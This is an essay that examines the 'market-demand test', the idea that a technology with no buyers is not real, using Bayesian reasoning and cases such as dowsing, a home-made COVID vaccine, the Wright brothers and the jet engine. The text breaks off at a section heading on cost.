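# Does a lack of buyers show that a technology is not real?

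## The argument that a real technology would already be making money

The market-demand test is the inference that if a technology worked, somebody would be making money from it, so one that nobody pays for must be speculative or pseudoscientific. People use it to dismiss a technology without examining how it is supposed to work. The test is appealing partly because it requires very little expertise. A person who knows no geology can still find out whether oil companies employ dowsers, who claim to locate underground water or oil with a hand-held rod. People apply the same reasoning to homeopathy and astrology, and also to artificial intelligence, fusion power and quantum computing.

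The best-known version of this argument is Randall Munroe's xkcd web comic *The Economic Argument* (2010), a table with three columns. The first lists each "crazy phenomenon", and the second names the business in which companies would be making a lot of money from it if it were real. The third, headed "Are they?", has a tick wherever companies are doing so. The comic matches dowsing and remote viewing (the supposed power to see distant places with the mind) with oil prospecting, astrology and tarot with financial and business planning, homeopathy with cutting the cost of health care, and curses with the military.

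Only two of the eleven phenomena have a tick, relativity and quantum electrodynamics (the quantum theory of light and electric charge). Munroe pairs relativity with GPS devices and quantum electrodynamics with semiconductor circuit design. Both theories sound at least as strange as astrology to someone hearing of them for the first time, so strangeness cannot explain which rows have ticks. Munroe concludes in the caption that anyone who keeps defending the other nine will eventually have to argue that "modern capitalism isn't that ruthlessly profit-focused".

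In the xkcd comic's title text, which appears when a reader holds the mouse over the picture, Munroe warns against confusing the argument with "selling this stuff to OTHER people who think it works", which he says corporate accountants don't object to. A shop that sells homeopathic pills earns money whenever a customer believes in them, whatever the pills do, but an insurer that replaced expensive drugs with the pills would save money only if its patients recovered. Similarly, an astrologer collects a fee for each consultation, but a fund that traded on horoscopes would get rich only if horoscopes predicted prices.

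Sceptics of alternative medicine quickly took up the comic. The surgeon David Gorski, blogging as Orac, wrote *The economic argument against woo…* just after attending a symposium where people asked why mainstream science does not accept such treatments. One answer given there was that, if they worked, there would be money to make "off of people other than the marks who believe in this stuff". In *how webcomics tackle woo with humor and logic* (2010), a blogger at Weird Things used the argument against the idea that industry suppresses these methods to protect its profits. The blogger wrote that people who take big risks to make money either avoid the methods or try them briefly and give up, and that a conspiracy is a poor explanation for this.

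### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the technology worked, some firm could earn or save a lot of money by using it.
2. Firms pursue profit hard enough that at least one of them would have found this out and acted on it by now.
3. No firm is using the technology in this way.
4. Therefore the technology does not work.

The argument is valid, and its form is called *modus tollens*: if A then B; not B; therefore not A. But a valid argument cannot make anyone more certain of its conclusion than they are of its premises, and a person who finds the conclusion unbelievable can reject a premise instead. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay that reprints the comic as an illustration, is about this move. When two claims contradict each other, working out which is false requires other evidence.

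A convinced dowser can therefore accept every step of Munroe's logic and go on dowsing, by denying premise 2. Munroe's caption allows for this, but he trusts that few readers will do it, since most people are surer that oil companies are greedy than that dowsing works. He is probably right about dowsing, because dowsers also fail direct tests. But when a technology has good laboratory evidence behind it, we can start from the evidence that it works. The missing buyers then suggest that the invention is worth less than its admirers think, or that firms are slower than premise 2 assumes.

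The relativity row shows how much the argument depends on the words "by now". Einstein worked out his two theories of relativity between 1905 and 1915. The first satellite of the GPS programme went up in June 1977, according to *Article spotlight* (2026), a historical summary from the American Institute of Physics. The physicist Carroll Alley had calculated that clocks in orbit would run fast by 445 parts in a trillion, enough to use up the system's whole allowance for error within seconds. Some people involved doubted that the effect was real, so the satellite carried a switch to turn the correction for relativity on and off. The correction proved necessary. Without such corrections, GPS positions would drift by more than eleven kilometres a day, according to Kaiser's *Secret Clocks* (2026).

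In 1950 this row of the table would have been blank for relativity, and anyone who rejected the theory for that reason would have been wrong. The first customer was the US Department of Defense, not a profit-seeking company. GPS began as one of the department's secret projects, and its full accuracy became broadly available to commercial users only in 2000.

The row is also odd because oil companies would use dowsing to find oil if it worked, but relativity isn't what makes satellite navigation possible. If clocks in orbit kept the same time as clocks on the ground, engineers could still build GPS, and more easily. Because the clocks don't, a firm or an army that gets relativity wrong will get its positions wrong. That is strong evidence for the theory, but it comes from a working device and has little to do with profits.

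### Three market signals

The market gives at least three readings, and they can conflict, though people who apply the test often speak as if there were only one.

Three commercial signals could suggest that a technology is real. The first is sales to customers, which show that people expect something from the product. If customers can easily check whether they got it, repeat sales also give some evidence that the product works. The second is use by firms that gain only if the technology works, such as a drilling company whose income depends on striking oil. Munroe counts only this signal. The third is investment in the technology's future, which reflects what investors expect or have heard and can be large even when there is no product.

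*Demand* here covers sales and use by firms, since in both cases somebody pays for what the technology does now. It does not include investment, which swindlers have raised even for perpetual motion machines by telling investors that the machines were still under development.

One of Orac's readers pointed out that the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, had just agreed to pay about $4 billion for NBTY, a maker of vitamins and supplements. NBTY's customers were spending a great deal too, and Carlyle stood to profit if people went on buying supplements, whether or not the supplements did them any good. Munroe sets aside this kind of money in the title text.

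### What "not real" can mean

The argument's conclusion is as ambiguous as its evidence. A person who calls a technology "not real" may mean any of five things, and a lack of buyers is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

| What "not real" means | Example | What a lack of buyers could show |
|---|---|---|
| The principle cannot work | A perpetual motion machine | Something, if no other explanation for the lack of buyers is plausible |
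| It could work but does not yet | A commercial fusion power station | That no finished product exists, but little about whether one is possible |
| It works, but too poorly or at too high a price | Ploughing with horses where tractors are cheap | A good deal, since buyers compare it with the alternatives |
| It works and nobody wants it | A reliable machine for peeling grapes | Only that nobody wants it |
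| The claims made for it are pseudoscience | Homeopathy | Nothing directly |

A technology may have no buyers because it is impossible, unfinished, overpriced or unwanted. Someone who concludes from the lack of sales that the principle is impossible has ignored the other three explanations. Critics tend to make this mistake gradually. They first establish that a technology is not worth its price, which the lack of buyers does support, and then talk as though it were physically impossible.

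In *With all this Pseudoscience, Why so Little Pseudotechnology?*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2021) defines a *pseudotechnology* as an alleged technology that is beyond repair for its intended purpose because it rests on "construction principles that cannot be made to work". He gives the example of a bicycle with two flat tyres and a broken chain, which nobody can ride but which is still a bicycle. Even if its frame also had cracks that no one could mend, it would not be a pseudotechnology, because other machines built on the same principles work. A perpetual motion machine is a pseudotechnology because no machine built on its principles can run, however well it is made. A shop could sell neither the broken bicycle nor the perpetual motion machine, so a lack of sales does not show which one is the pseudotechnology.

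Under the definition, whether something is a pseudotechnology also depends on what it is supposed to do. Dowsers usually present the rod as a detector of some energy field that instruments cannot pick up, and Hansson counts the rod, described that way, as a clear pseudotechnology. He would find it harder to dismiss if it were presented as a way of drawing out the dowser's own hunches about where to dig.

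*Pseudoscience* is a different charge, because it concerns a doctrine and the way people promote it. Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets three conditions, so being wrong is not enough. The doctrine must deal with matters within the domain of science, it must be severely unreliable, and its proponents must falsely present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. Hansson calls a biochemist's sloppy experiments on all sorts of questions bad science. The work becomes pseudoscience when the biochemist keeps producing sloppy experiments to support one pet protein theory that other scientists reject.

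The encyclopedia entry also reproduces a typical checklist for spotting pseudoscience. Its seven items include relying on experiments that nobody else can repeat, handpicking examples, being unwilling to test the theory and ignoring results that refute it. Neither the checklist nor Hansson's three conditions mentions sales, customers or profit. A company that openly admits its reactor does not work yet is not promoting a pseudoscience, even if it has no customers, whereas a homeopath with many patients is.

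Hansson thinks that bad technology is exposed by use rather than by the market. In April 2020 he found almost 700 times as many Google results for "pseudoscience" as for "pseudotechnology". He explains the difference by arguing that many claims about devices are *immediately falsifiable*, meaning that one easy observation can show they are false. Anyone can check whether a desk lamp works by pressing the switch, so few people try to sell lamps that do not light. The pseudotechnologies that do sell mostly promise effects too vague or irregular to check this way. This supports a modest version of the market-demand test, in which buyers matter because they try the technology out, though an engineer can also try it out on a test bench without buying it.

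### Early objections to the comic

Readers began arguing with Munroe within days. Los Thunderlads' *The economic argument* contains some of the better objections, several from "woodrobin", a commenter on the comic's forum.

Woodrobin first objected that the dowsing row is factually wrong. Some oil prospectors and well-diggers do use dowsers, though less often than they used to. But whether they use dowsers does not settle whether dowsing works. Horses can still pull ploughs, for example, even though hardly anyone outside the Amish and poorer countries uses them for it any more. The blogger at Los Thunderlads added that defenders of dowsing usually claim only that it finds water near the surface, whereas most oil prospecting is for deposits deep underground.

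Horses lost their buyers to a better technology, which shows that a lack of demand is poor evidence that a technology is impossible. The example does less to support dowsing, which has no comparable record of visible success. Hansson gives a plausible account of why prospectors who hire dowsers might be satisfied. A dowser who recognises plants that need damp soil may make small unconscious hand movements when passing them, and so do better than chance. A proper blindfold removes this advantage. Remote viewing had an even better-funded trial. According to *The Economic Argument* on explain xkcd, a reader-written guide to the comics, the US Army studied it seriously in a series of programmes that ended in 1995, after reviews found that its success rate was no better than chance. The Army had every reason to want remote viewing, so its decision to give it up after trying it is much stronger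 evidence against it than a lack of interest from buyers who never looked into it.

Woodrobin objected to the health care row, doubting that anybody in American medicine wants to cut costs through treatment, since doctors and hospitals earn money by treating people and insurers can save money more easily by refusing to pay. A commenter on Orac's post argued that an effective treatment for a previously untreatable condition would probably raise spending. Others answered that homeopathic remedies contain almost no active ingredient and should cost almost nothing to make, so if they worked, a drug company could adopt them and drive its rivals out of business. One reader found a homeopathic headache remedy priced at $8, while three times as much aspirin cost $2.

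The reply is persuasive about homeopathy, where the potential savings would be so large that some firm ought to want them. But Woodrobin's point still holds as a criticism of premise 1, because a technology can benefit patients or the public without making money for whoever would have to adopt it.

Another of Orac's commenters argued that the title text is circular, because one must already know which phenomena are real to distinguish industries that profit because a phenomenon is real from those that profit from the gullible. The response was that the second column contains only uses that pay off if the phenomenon works. Many people make money selling homeopathy, but nobody has used it to lower the cost of health care. Los Thunderlads' blogger still found the distinction tenuous, arguing that markets reward whatever satisfies paying customers, whether or not it is true.

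The defenders are more convincing here, at least about oil. A drilling company can count its dry wells without settling whether dowsing is real. Business planning is harder to judge, because a firm may consult an astrologer, have a good year and never learn that the two were unconnected. One commenter recalled that Orange County, California, had taken investment advice from a mail-order psychic before the speculation that bankrupted it. A firm's use of a method is therefore good evidence for the method only when the firm can tell whether its success came from the method or from luck.

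The strongest objection concerns the word "eventually". The blogger at Los Thunderlads accepted that competition may weed out irrational practices in the long run, but pointed out that the long run can be very long. Firms often copy their competitors, and a bad habit does them little harm as long as every rival shares it. The blog's example is major league baseball. By its count, professional baseball had been segregated for 67 years when the Dodgers signed Jackie Robinson, even though everyone could see that many Black players were as good as anyone in the league. After that signing, no club could hold out for long. If owners could ignore such an obvious opportunity for profit for two generations, other businesses could presumably overlook a productive method that is harder to see.

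Baseball is a favourable case for this objection because a small group of owners controlled who could compete. By contrast, anyone with a forked stick and some land can try dowsing, and people have been free to do so for centuries. But Munroe does not say how long "eventually" is, so premise 2 cannot be checked.

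## How the absence of buyers can count as evidence

Premise 2 becomes easier to check if we replace "eventually" with a probability. The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that a real technology would have visible demand by now. It will be different for a rod that people have carried for centuries and for an effect that a laboratory reported last month. Useless things find buyers too, so we also need a *false-alarm rate*, f, which is the probability that a technology that is not real would have visible demand by now.

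### A rule for missing demand

Bayes' theorem gives how much new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks a technology is 20% likely to be real gives it odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. We multiply those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the technology is real than if it is not.

A real technology has no visible demand with probability 1 − d, and a technology that is not real has none with probability 1 − f. That gives the rule:

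- If there is no demand, multiply the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f).
- If there is demand, multiply the odds by d/f.

To illustrate with dowsing, if we assume that rods can find oil, there might be a 95% chance that we would see oil companies using them routinely by now (d = 0.95). If the rods are useless, there might still be a 20% chance of seeing this, because companies can be gullible (f = 0.2). With these made-up numbers, the absence of routine use multiplies the odds that dowsing works by 0.05/0.8, or one-sixteenth. A person who began at 50% should end just below 6%.

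A lack of buyers is much weaker evidence against a physical effect that one laboratory reported a month ago, because hardly anyone could have turned it into a product yet. In this case, d might be 0.1 and f 0.05. The lack of buyers then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, so someone who began at 50% should move only to about 49%.

| Case (illustrative numbers) | d | f | No demand: 50% becomes | Demand: 50% becomes |
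|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil companies using dowsing | 0.95 | 0.2 | 6% | 83% |
| Customers for a month-old laboratory effect | 0.1 | 0.05 | 49% | 67% |
| Students for a course in beating the stock market | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 20% |

In the last row, f is larger than d. Someone who could beat the market would probably earn more by trading quietly than by teaching, while someone who couldn't would have good reason to sell lessons. The course is therefore evidence against the method, and its absence would be slight evidence for it. In such cases the market-demand test gives the wrong answer even when the customers are counted accurately.

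Even when d is larger than f, a lack of buyers can divide the odds that the technology is real by at most 1/(1 − d), the factor when f is zero. If d is 0.5, the odds can at most halve. A tenfold cut requires d to be at least 0.9. So a lack of buyers is strong evidence only for someone who already has good reason to think that buyers would have come if the technology were real.

We can also use the rule to compare the strength of demand and missing demand as evidence. If d is larger than f, demand is the stronger evidence when the two add up to less than 1, and missing demand is stronger when they add up to more. Both numbers are usually small for young technologies, so a first serious customer is informative, but not having one yet is only weak evidence against the technology.

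Each market signal has its own d and f. For homeopathic pills, f is high for sales to patients and much lower for use by insurers. In general, d is low when a working invention still lacks something that buyers need, and f is high when buyers cannot tell whether a product works.

### Arguments from silence

Failing to find something can be evidence that it isn't there, despite the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) gives the example of a person who looks for lost keys on a bookshelf, sees only books and concludes that the keys are somewhere else. Astronomers reasoned in the same way when repeated searches failed to find Vulcan, a planet that was supposed to explain disturbances in Mercury's orbit. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that a search would have found the thing if it were there. That assumption is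 reasonable for keys on a bookshelf but not for a coin dropped in a hayfield, which a search could easily miss.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to examine the slogan. Biologists who think that two species share an ancestor expect intermediate forms to have existed, but few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. Nunley's *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry* reports that Sober advises defenders of common ancestry to argue that finding an intermediate supports their view far more than failing to find one supports their opponents' view.

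For example, suppose an intermediate form certainly existed if the two species share an ancestor, and had a 10% chance of existing if they don't. Suppose also that people have a 2% chance of finding a fossil of any form that existed. Finding the fossil would then multiply the odds of common ancestry by ten, while failing to find it would multiply them by about 0.98.

Nunley, who also accepts common ancestry, thinks the defence is deeply flawed, partly because it does not address the fossil record's most serious challenge to gradual evolution. The asymmetry is also only reassuring up to a point, because small effects accumulate. With the numbers above, a hundred independent gaps would cut the odds about sixfold. Similarly, a hundred industries that could use a technology but don't are stronger evidence against it than one. But the effects only accumulate this way if the cases are independent,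 and firms often copy each other or rely on the same experts. If ten oil companies ignore dowsing because they all read the same report, their ten refusals count for little more than one.

In *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg asks when a person may conclude that something is false because they haven't heard it. Roughly, the person's community must include people who would find out about such a thing and report it, enough time must have passed for them to do so, and the report must be likely to reach the person. Most of us meet these conditions for the assassination of a president, but very few do for the purchasing decisions of chemical companies. A person who says that nobody uses some industrial process often means only that they have never heard of anyone using it.

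Historians face the same problem when an old author fails to mention an event. Timothy McGrew's *The Argument from Silence* (2014) analyzes it with Bayes' theorem. For the silence to be strong evidence against the event, the author must have been likely to know of it and to write it down, and the writing must have been likely to survive. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* uses a similar Bayesian approach to assess such an argument in *Supernatural Religion*, Walter Cassels's Victorian inquiry into divine revelation.

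McGrew's chain applies easily to technology. Some firm must learn that the technology exists, decide to pay for it, and do so where outsiders can see. If each step has a 90% chance given the one before, the chance of all three, d, is only about 0.73, and missing demand cuts the odds that the technology is real by less than a factor of four. People who apply the market-demand test tend to think hard about the second step, because it concerns greed, and forget the other two.

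Whether outsiders can see that a technology has buyers depends partly on who is keeping quiet. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models a silent source as balancing what it wants its audience to believe against outside constraints on what it can say. A start-up that needs investors would announce its first big customer at once, so its silence is evidence that it doesn't have one. A supplier to an intelligence agency may have a dozen customers but be forbidden to name them.

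A lack of arguments can count as evidence, just as a lack of buyers can. Eva and Hartmann (2017) show in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that, under certain conditions, the lack of any argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it. If a machine's most knowledgeable admirers have had years to think of a use for it and can't name one, that is a reason to doubt it has one, even without sales figures.

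Textbooks have traditionally listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, but people do not treat all such arguments alike. Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn tested this in *A Bayesian Approach to the Argument from Ignorance* (2004). Participants read short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another that a drug did or did not have side effects. The listener's existing belief was either weak or strong, and the speaker cited either one experiment or fifty. Participants then rated how strongly the listener should believe the conclusion.

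The participants rated simple, made-up dialogues about whether a drug had side effects. They found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and were also influenced by what the listener in the dialogue already believed. Arguments that the drug had side effects persuaded them more than arguments that it had none, but they did not dismiss the negative arguments. Oaksford and Hahn concluded that the classic bad examples, such as "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't", are weak arguments with the same form as good ones. The dialogues stated how many experiments had been done, whereas someone judging a new battery has to guess how many firms have looked at it, and the experiment does not show that people guess well.

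### The home-made COVID vaccine

People rarely put numbers on the market-demand test, but some members of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, came close during the pandemic. In February 2021 the user johnswentworth, in *Making Vaccine*, described mixing a COVID vaccine at home and inhaling it through the nose. The active ingredients were peptides, short pieces of the virus's proteins, which he had ordered custom-made from a company. He reported that he and his girlfriend spent about $1,000 on materials and equipment, enough for some 500 doses. The recipe came from RaDVaC, a non-profit whose members include the Harvard geneticist George Church. Its members had been taking their own vaccines since March 2020, according to *US scientists taking home-made Covid vaccines* in Times Higher Education.

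A commenter called "cursed" praised the effort but gave it a 1–2% chance of having immunised anyone. Cursed asked why drug companies were spending billions on complex mRNA vaccines if a few peptides in a solution worked just as well. Another commenter, "Dentin", who had also bought peptides, put the chance of effectively full immunity at 75%, but thought 1–2% was a reasonable place to start and suggested how someone might reach that estimate. Fraud is common, so their first guess should be very low. They might raise it to a "handful of percent" because a couple of LessWrong members thought the vaccine was fine, then lower it to 1–2% because there were no commercial products. Cursed said that this explained the estimate pretty well.

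We can calculate the detection rate, d, from these figures. If "a handful" means 5%, the odds before considering the market were 5 to 95. At 1.5%, the odds afterwards were 1.5 to 98.5, so the absence of products multiplied the odds by about 0.29. If a useless vaccine of this kind had a 5% chance of reaching the market, then 1 − d is 0.29 × 0.95, and d is about 0.72. If "a handful" means 3% instead, d is about 0.53.

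So the estimate assumed that, if the vaccine worked, there was a better than even chance that some company would already be selling a similar one, less than a year after RaDVaC's members took their first doses. Cursed had a good argument for a high figure: the entire world was desperate for a way to stop COVID, so the vaccine had a number of potential buyers that few other inventions have had.

Most of the thread's other evidence points to a much lower one. Dentin wrote that the vaccine needed several irritating doses a few days apart, that people tended to blow it out of their noses, and that the peptides didn't keep for long. Johnswentworth argued that clinical trials are slow and expensive, and that companies prefer to do what they already know how to do. Another commenter calculated that materials and labour cost pennies a dose, so the main expense was trials and the risk of failing them.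 A vaccine that works could therefore still be waiting for trials.

A d of 0.2 seems more plausible for February 2021. With f still at 0.05, the absence of products would have lowered a 5% estimate to about 4%, so nearly all of cursed's scepticism would have needed other grounds. A commenter with decades in the pharmaceutical industry said that the body breaks peptides down very quickly and generally responds to them less strongly than to whole viral proteins. Another pointed out that most potential drugs fail in testing. These are better reasons for doubt than the state of the market, because they concern whether the vaccine works.

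The user "dxu" objected that asking why companies hadn't done this assumed that commercial vaccine-makers would already have found every easy home remedy. In dxu's view, nobody should need a list of obstacles before rejecting that assumption. This objection dismisses the question too quickly, because companies do find some things, though not everything, and d measures how often.

Cursed then offered to bet $100 at even odds that the experimenters would not get two positive antibody tests in a row. Johnswentworth declined because he expected the vaccine to produce antibodies in nasal mucus, and commercial tests use blood samples. He would have accepted odds of three to one.

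The first results arrived on 26 February, and both johnswentworth and his girlfriend tested negative (*RadVac Commercial Antibody Test Results*, 2021). The test detected only antibodies to the virus's spike protein. Because of a delivery delay, their first three doses had contained only one of the recipe's three spike peptides, and the later doses had not had time to work. He lowered his estimate from about 75% to 60–70%.

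The rule for missing demand also applies to missing antibodies. Before the test, johnswentworth gave the vaccine a 75% chance of working and the test roughly a 25% chance of coming back positive. If only a working vaccine could produce a positive result, then a working vaccine had a one-in-three chance of producing one. A negative result should therefore multiply the odds that the vaccine works by about two-thirds, which lowers johnswentworth's estimate from 75% to 67%. The same calculation lowers cursed's estimate from 1.5% to 1%, so the two were almost as far apart after the test as before it.

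Johnswentworth next tried to detect antibodies in his own nasal samples. *Another RadVac Testing Update*, written that March, describes nine home tests. The results were mostly noise, since samples that should have stayed clear often turned blue. He also inhaled the peptides without the other ingredients and was congested for a couple of days, while plain water had no such effect. Mainly because of this result, he became about 90% confident that the vaccine had worked. Commenters replied that irritation or a placebo effect might explain the congestion, and he agreed that the peptides' smell would make a blind test difficult.

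He caught COVID in May 2022, about 15 months after the home-made doses and 13 months after a conventional vaccine, and said the evidence on whether RaDVaC had helped was ambiguous. Nobody in the thread found out who was right. Selling a vaccine normally requires trials that would have settled the question, so the lack of a product was mostly a sign that nobody had run them.

### The Wright brothers and the missing reporters

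The Wright brothers' aeroplane is a better test of the rule, because we know that it flew. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903 and spent the next two years improving the machine in a field near Dayton, Ohio. Late in 1905 a Paris motoring paper printed a letter from them describing flights of up to 38 kilometres. Scientific American responded on 13 January 1906 with *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, a clear case of an argument from silence.

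The magazine asked whether such flights could have taken place near a fairly large town without the newspapers noticing. It observed that the American reporter "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face". It also wondered why the brothers wanted to sell their invention to France for a million francs, when surely they would approach their own government first.

The first question assumes that newspapers would almost certainly have reported the flights, but the Wrights were trying to avoid coverage. In May 1905 Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer and friend, that "our machine is a complete secret", and worried that more flying might expose it. Amos Root, a beekeeper who had watched the brothers fly, had already described what he saw in *Wright Brothers*, published in Gleanings in Bee Culture on January 1, 1905. Editors in New York had apparently missed it.

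The magazine could have been nearly right about reporters and still have drawn far too strong a conclusion. Suppose the press had a 99% chance of finding real flights if the inventors weren't hiding them well, and a 10% chance if they were. If the editors thought there was a 10% chance of such secrecy, the overall chance of silence about real flights would be 0.9 × 0.01 plus 0.1 × 0.9, or about 10%. If they ignored secrecy, it would be 1%. Allowing for a small chance that reporters weren't in a position to notice therefore makes their silence about ten times weaker as evidence against the flights.

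The Wright brothers first offered their airplane to their own government, which turned them down. On 18 January 1905 they wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, in a letter that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted in *The First Airplane Offer* (2002). They reported 105 flights during 1904, including two of five minutes each at 35 miles an hour, and offered to supply machines for scouting and carrying messages in war.

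Nevin's office passed the letter to the War Department, whose Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied with what seems to have been a standard refusal. Fred Kelly's biography *The Wright Brothers*, available online from Dayton History Books, quotes the correspondence. The Board said it had received many requests for money to develop flying machines and could not grant them, though the brothers had not asked for money. It added that their machine had apparently "not yet been brought to the stage of practical operation", although they had just described a machine in operation.

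The Wright brothers offered their airplane to the US Army again on 9 October 1905, four days after flying 24 miles. The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification repeated that it would not fund the development of flying machines, and asked for drawings. When the brothers asked what performance the Army would require, the Board resolved on 24 October that it "does not care to formulate any requirements" until someone had shown it a machine that could fly level and carry an operator. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had advised the brothers, thought the officials were fools.

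Chanute was a little unfair to the officials. They received many letters from people claiming to have flying machines and perpetual motion machines, nearly all of them worthless, so they were right to start out doubtful. Their mistake was not to investigate further, when they could easily have sent an officer to Dayton. The Wrights made this harder by refusing to fly for a possible buyer until the buyer had signed an agreement, although they asked for no payment until the machine had passed its trials. Britain's military attaché wanted to see a flight before any agreement, the Wrights refused, and in December 1906 the British declined to buy.

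None of these governments had tested the aeroplane and judged it inadequate, as the US Army later did with remote viewing, so their refusals gave almost no information about whether the aeroplane flew. Outsiders also couldn't see the American refusals. In December 1905 Wilbur wrote to Chanute that the best course for the War Department letters was "complete suppression", and that he hoped to sell the invention "as a strict secret". Five weeks later Scientific American took the lack of any known approach to Washington as grounds for suspicion.

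To its credit, the magazine then sought direct evidence. The Wrights had given the Aero Club of America the names of 17 people who had seen them fly, and the editors sent all of them a list of questions. Eleven replied. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, published in Scientific American on 7 April 1906, accepted the flights and credited the brothers with solving "the problem of the century". The letters had settled in less than three months a question that a year without newspaper stories had left open.

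The brothers would not have a buyer for almost two more years. By the middle of 1906 General William Crozier, the Board's new president, had seen an Aero Club bulletin describing the 24-mile flight. He said he might send someone to Dayton, but nobody came. Kelly's explanation is that officers were reluctant to admit their blunder and the Wrights were too offended to make the first move. Price also became an obstacle. In May 1907 the brothers asked for $100,000, more than the Board had. They later agreed between themselves to accept $25,000.

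The Army advertised for a flying machine on 23 December 1907, more than four years after the first flight, and signed a contract with the Wrights on 10 February 1908, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright Brothers, 1907*. The contract provided the test that each side had wanted on its own terms. The machine had to carry two people and enough fuel for 125 miles, and reach set speeds, before the Army would accept it, as Bradsher explains in *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (2019). It flew faster than the contract required, and the Army paid $25,000 plus a $5,000 bonus, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Specification No. 486*.

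Many people in France doubted the Wright brothers until Wilbur flew there in 1908. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Ernest Archdeacon, one of their harshest critics, then admitted that they had "been accused of bluffing" for too long. Readers of Scientific American's second article could have reached that view two years earlier, when the aeroplane still had no customers.

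## What a working invention needs before anyone will buy it

The Wright brothers waited years for a contract, even though they had a working aeroplane and an obvious customer. An invention can work exactly as its inventor claims and still fail at several points in a firm's decision whether to pay for it. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg used the history of the previous two centuries to work out what those points are. He thought other writers had concentrated too much on whether an invention will work. He was more interested in why people who knew an invention worked so often misjudged what would become of it.

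From his account we can draw five conditions that a working invention must meet before anyone will buy it:

1. It does some job well enough.
2. It does the job at a price that compares well with the alternatives.
3. Its *complementary technologies* exist, meaning the other inventions without which it has little use.
4. The surrounding system of equipment, skills and rules has room for it.
5. Somebody sees the use and offers the product to people who would pay for it.

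Suppose that, within 20 years of its first demonstration, a real technology has a 70% chance of meeting the first condition, and a 70% chance of meeting each later one if it has met those before it. Its chance of meeting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If outsiders would notice the sales, this is also its detection rate, d. If f is 0.05, a lack of buyers after 20 years multiplies the odds that the technology is real by 0.83/0.95, so someone who began at 50% should drop only to about 47%.

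The words "if it has met those before it" matter because the conditions affect one another. Somebody who sees a valuable use for an invention may pay for the research that makes it better and cheaper. Multiplying the separate chances as if they were independent would then make d too low. Rosenberg warns that we know very little about how these uncertainties are related, even in hindsight. But d can never be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely condition. If an invention plainly needs something that does not exist yet, its d is close to zero.

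### Performance: the first computers and the jet engine

New technologies usually begin in what Rosenberg calls "a very primitive condition". The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, which did the job transistors do today. Even if each tube had only a one in 18,000 chance of failing on a given day, the machine would have lost one a day on average. According to Rosenberg, the prevailing view before 1950 was that a few computers could meet the world's demand.

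He thinks this view may not have been far wrong about computers like the ENIAC. A department store that declined to buy one would have been sensible. The mistake was to assume that later computers would be much like it, when engineers were about to make them far smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable. The lack of customers in the 1940s was therefore poor evidence about what computers could become, even though it was good evidence about the product on offer.

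The jet engine shows how suddenly performance can become good enough. In this type of gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, fuel burns in the air, and the hot gas spins a turbine. The turbine drives the compressor, and any energy left over can push an aircraft forwards. Frank Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, explained why most experts had expected very little energy to be left over. The metals of the time limited how hot the gas could be, and losses in the compressor and turbine seemed likely to use up nearly all the useful work.

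Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a perfect turbine would get 200 units of work out of the hot gas and a perfect compressor would need 100. If both machines are only 70% efficient, the turbine delivers 140 units and the compressor needs 143, so the engine cannot keep itself turning. At 80%, the turbine delivers 160 and the compressor needs 125, which leaves 35 units for flying. A modest improvement in both components makes the engine usable, but until shortly before that point, a buyer would have seen nothing worth paying for.

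Whittle thought that people had taken the usual low efficiencies for granted, and was convinced that engineers could raise them a great deal. NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023) explains that he also saw advantages in putting the turbine on an aeroplane, because cold air at high altitude makes the engine more efficient and the aircraft's own speed helps to compress the air. In 1923, Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards had calculated that a jet would burn five times as much fuel as a propeller engine at the highest speeds of the day, about 250 miles an hour, and had recommended against further research. He assumed that aircraft would keep flying at those speeds.

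Rosenberg gives the example of a National Academy of Sciences committee that examined the gas turbine in 1940. By his account, the committee called the turbine impractical for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing piston engines weighed little more than one. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

The committee deserves more credit than it gets in this story. The US Navy had asked it about ships. Two naval officers, Simpson and Sawyer, wrote in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (1950) that after almost two years of study the committee recommended that the Navy build and test a gas turbine, and the Navy ordered one that December. The committee also considered the engine hardly feasible for airplanes, but only "in its present state", according to a June 1940 passage reproduced on the web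 page *1791 First patent for a gas turbine (John Barber, United Kingdom)* (2011).

Its real mistake was to misjudge that state. A jet aircraft had already flown in Germany in August 1939, ten months earlier, but American officials seem not to have known. Secrecy hid the evidence, as it had for the Wrights. General Electric's engineers remained doubtful even after they received the plans for Whittle's engine and an actual engine in 1941. In NASA's account, one of the British engineers who brought it over recalled that the Americans would not believe it could work until they saw it running.

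### Cost: what the alternatives can do

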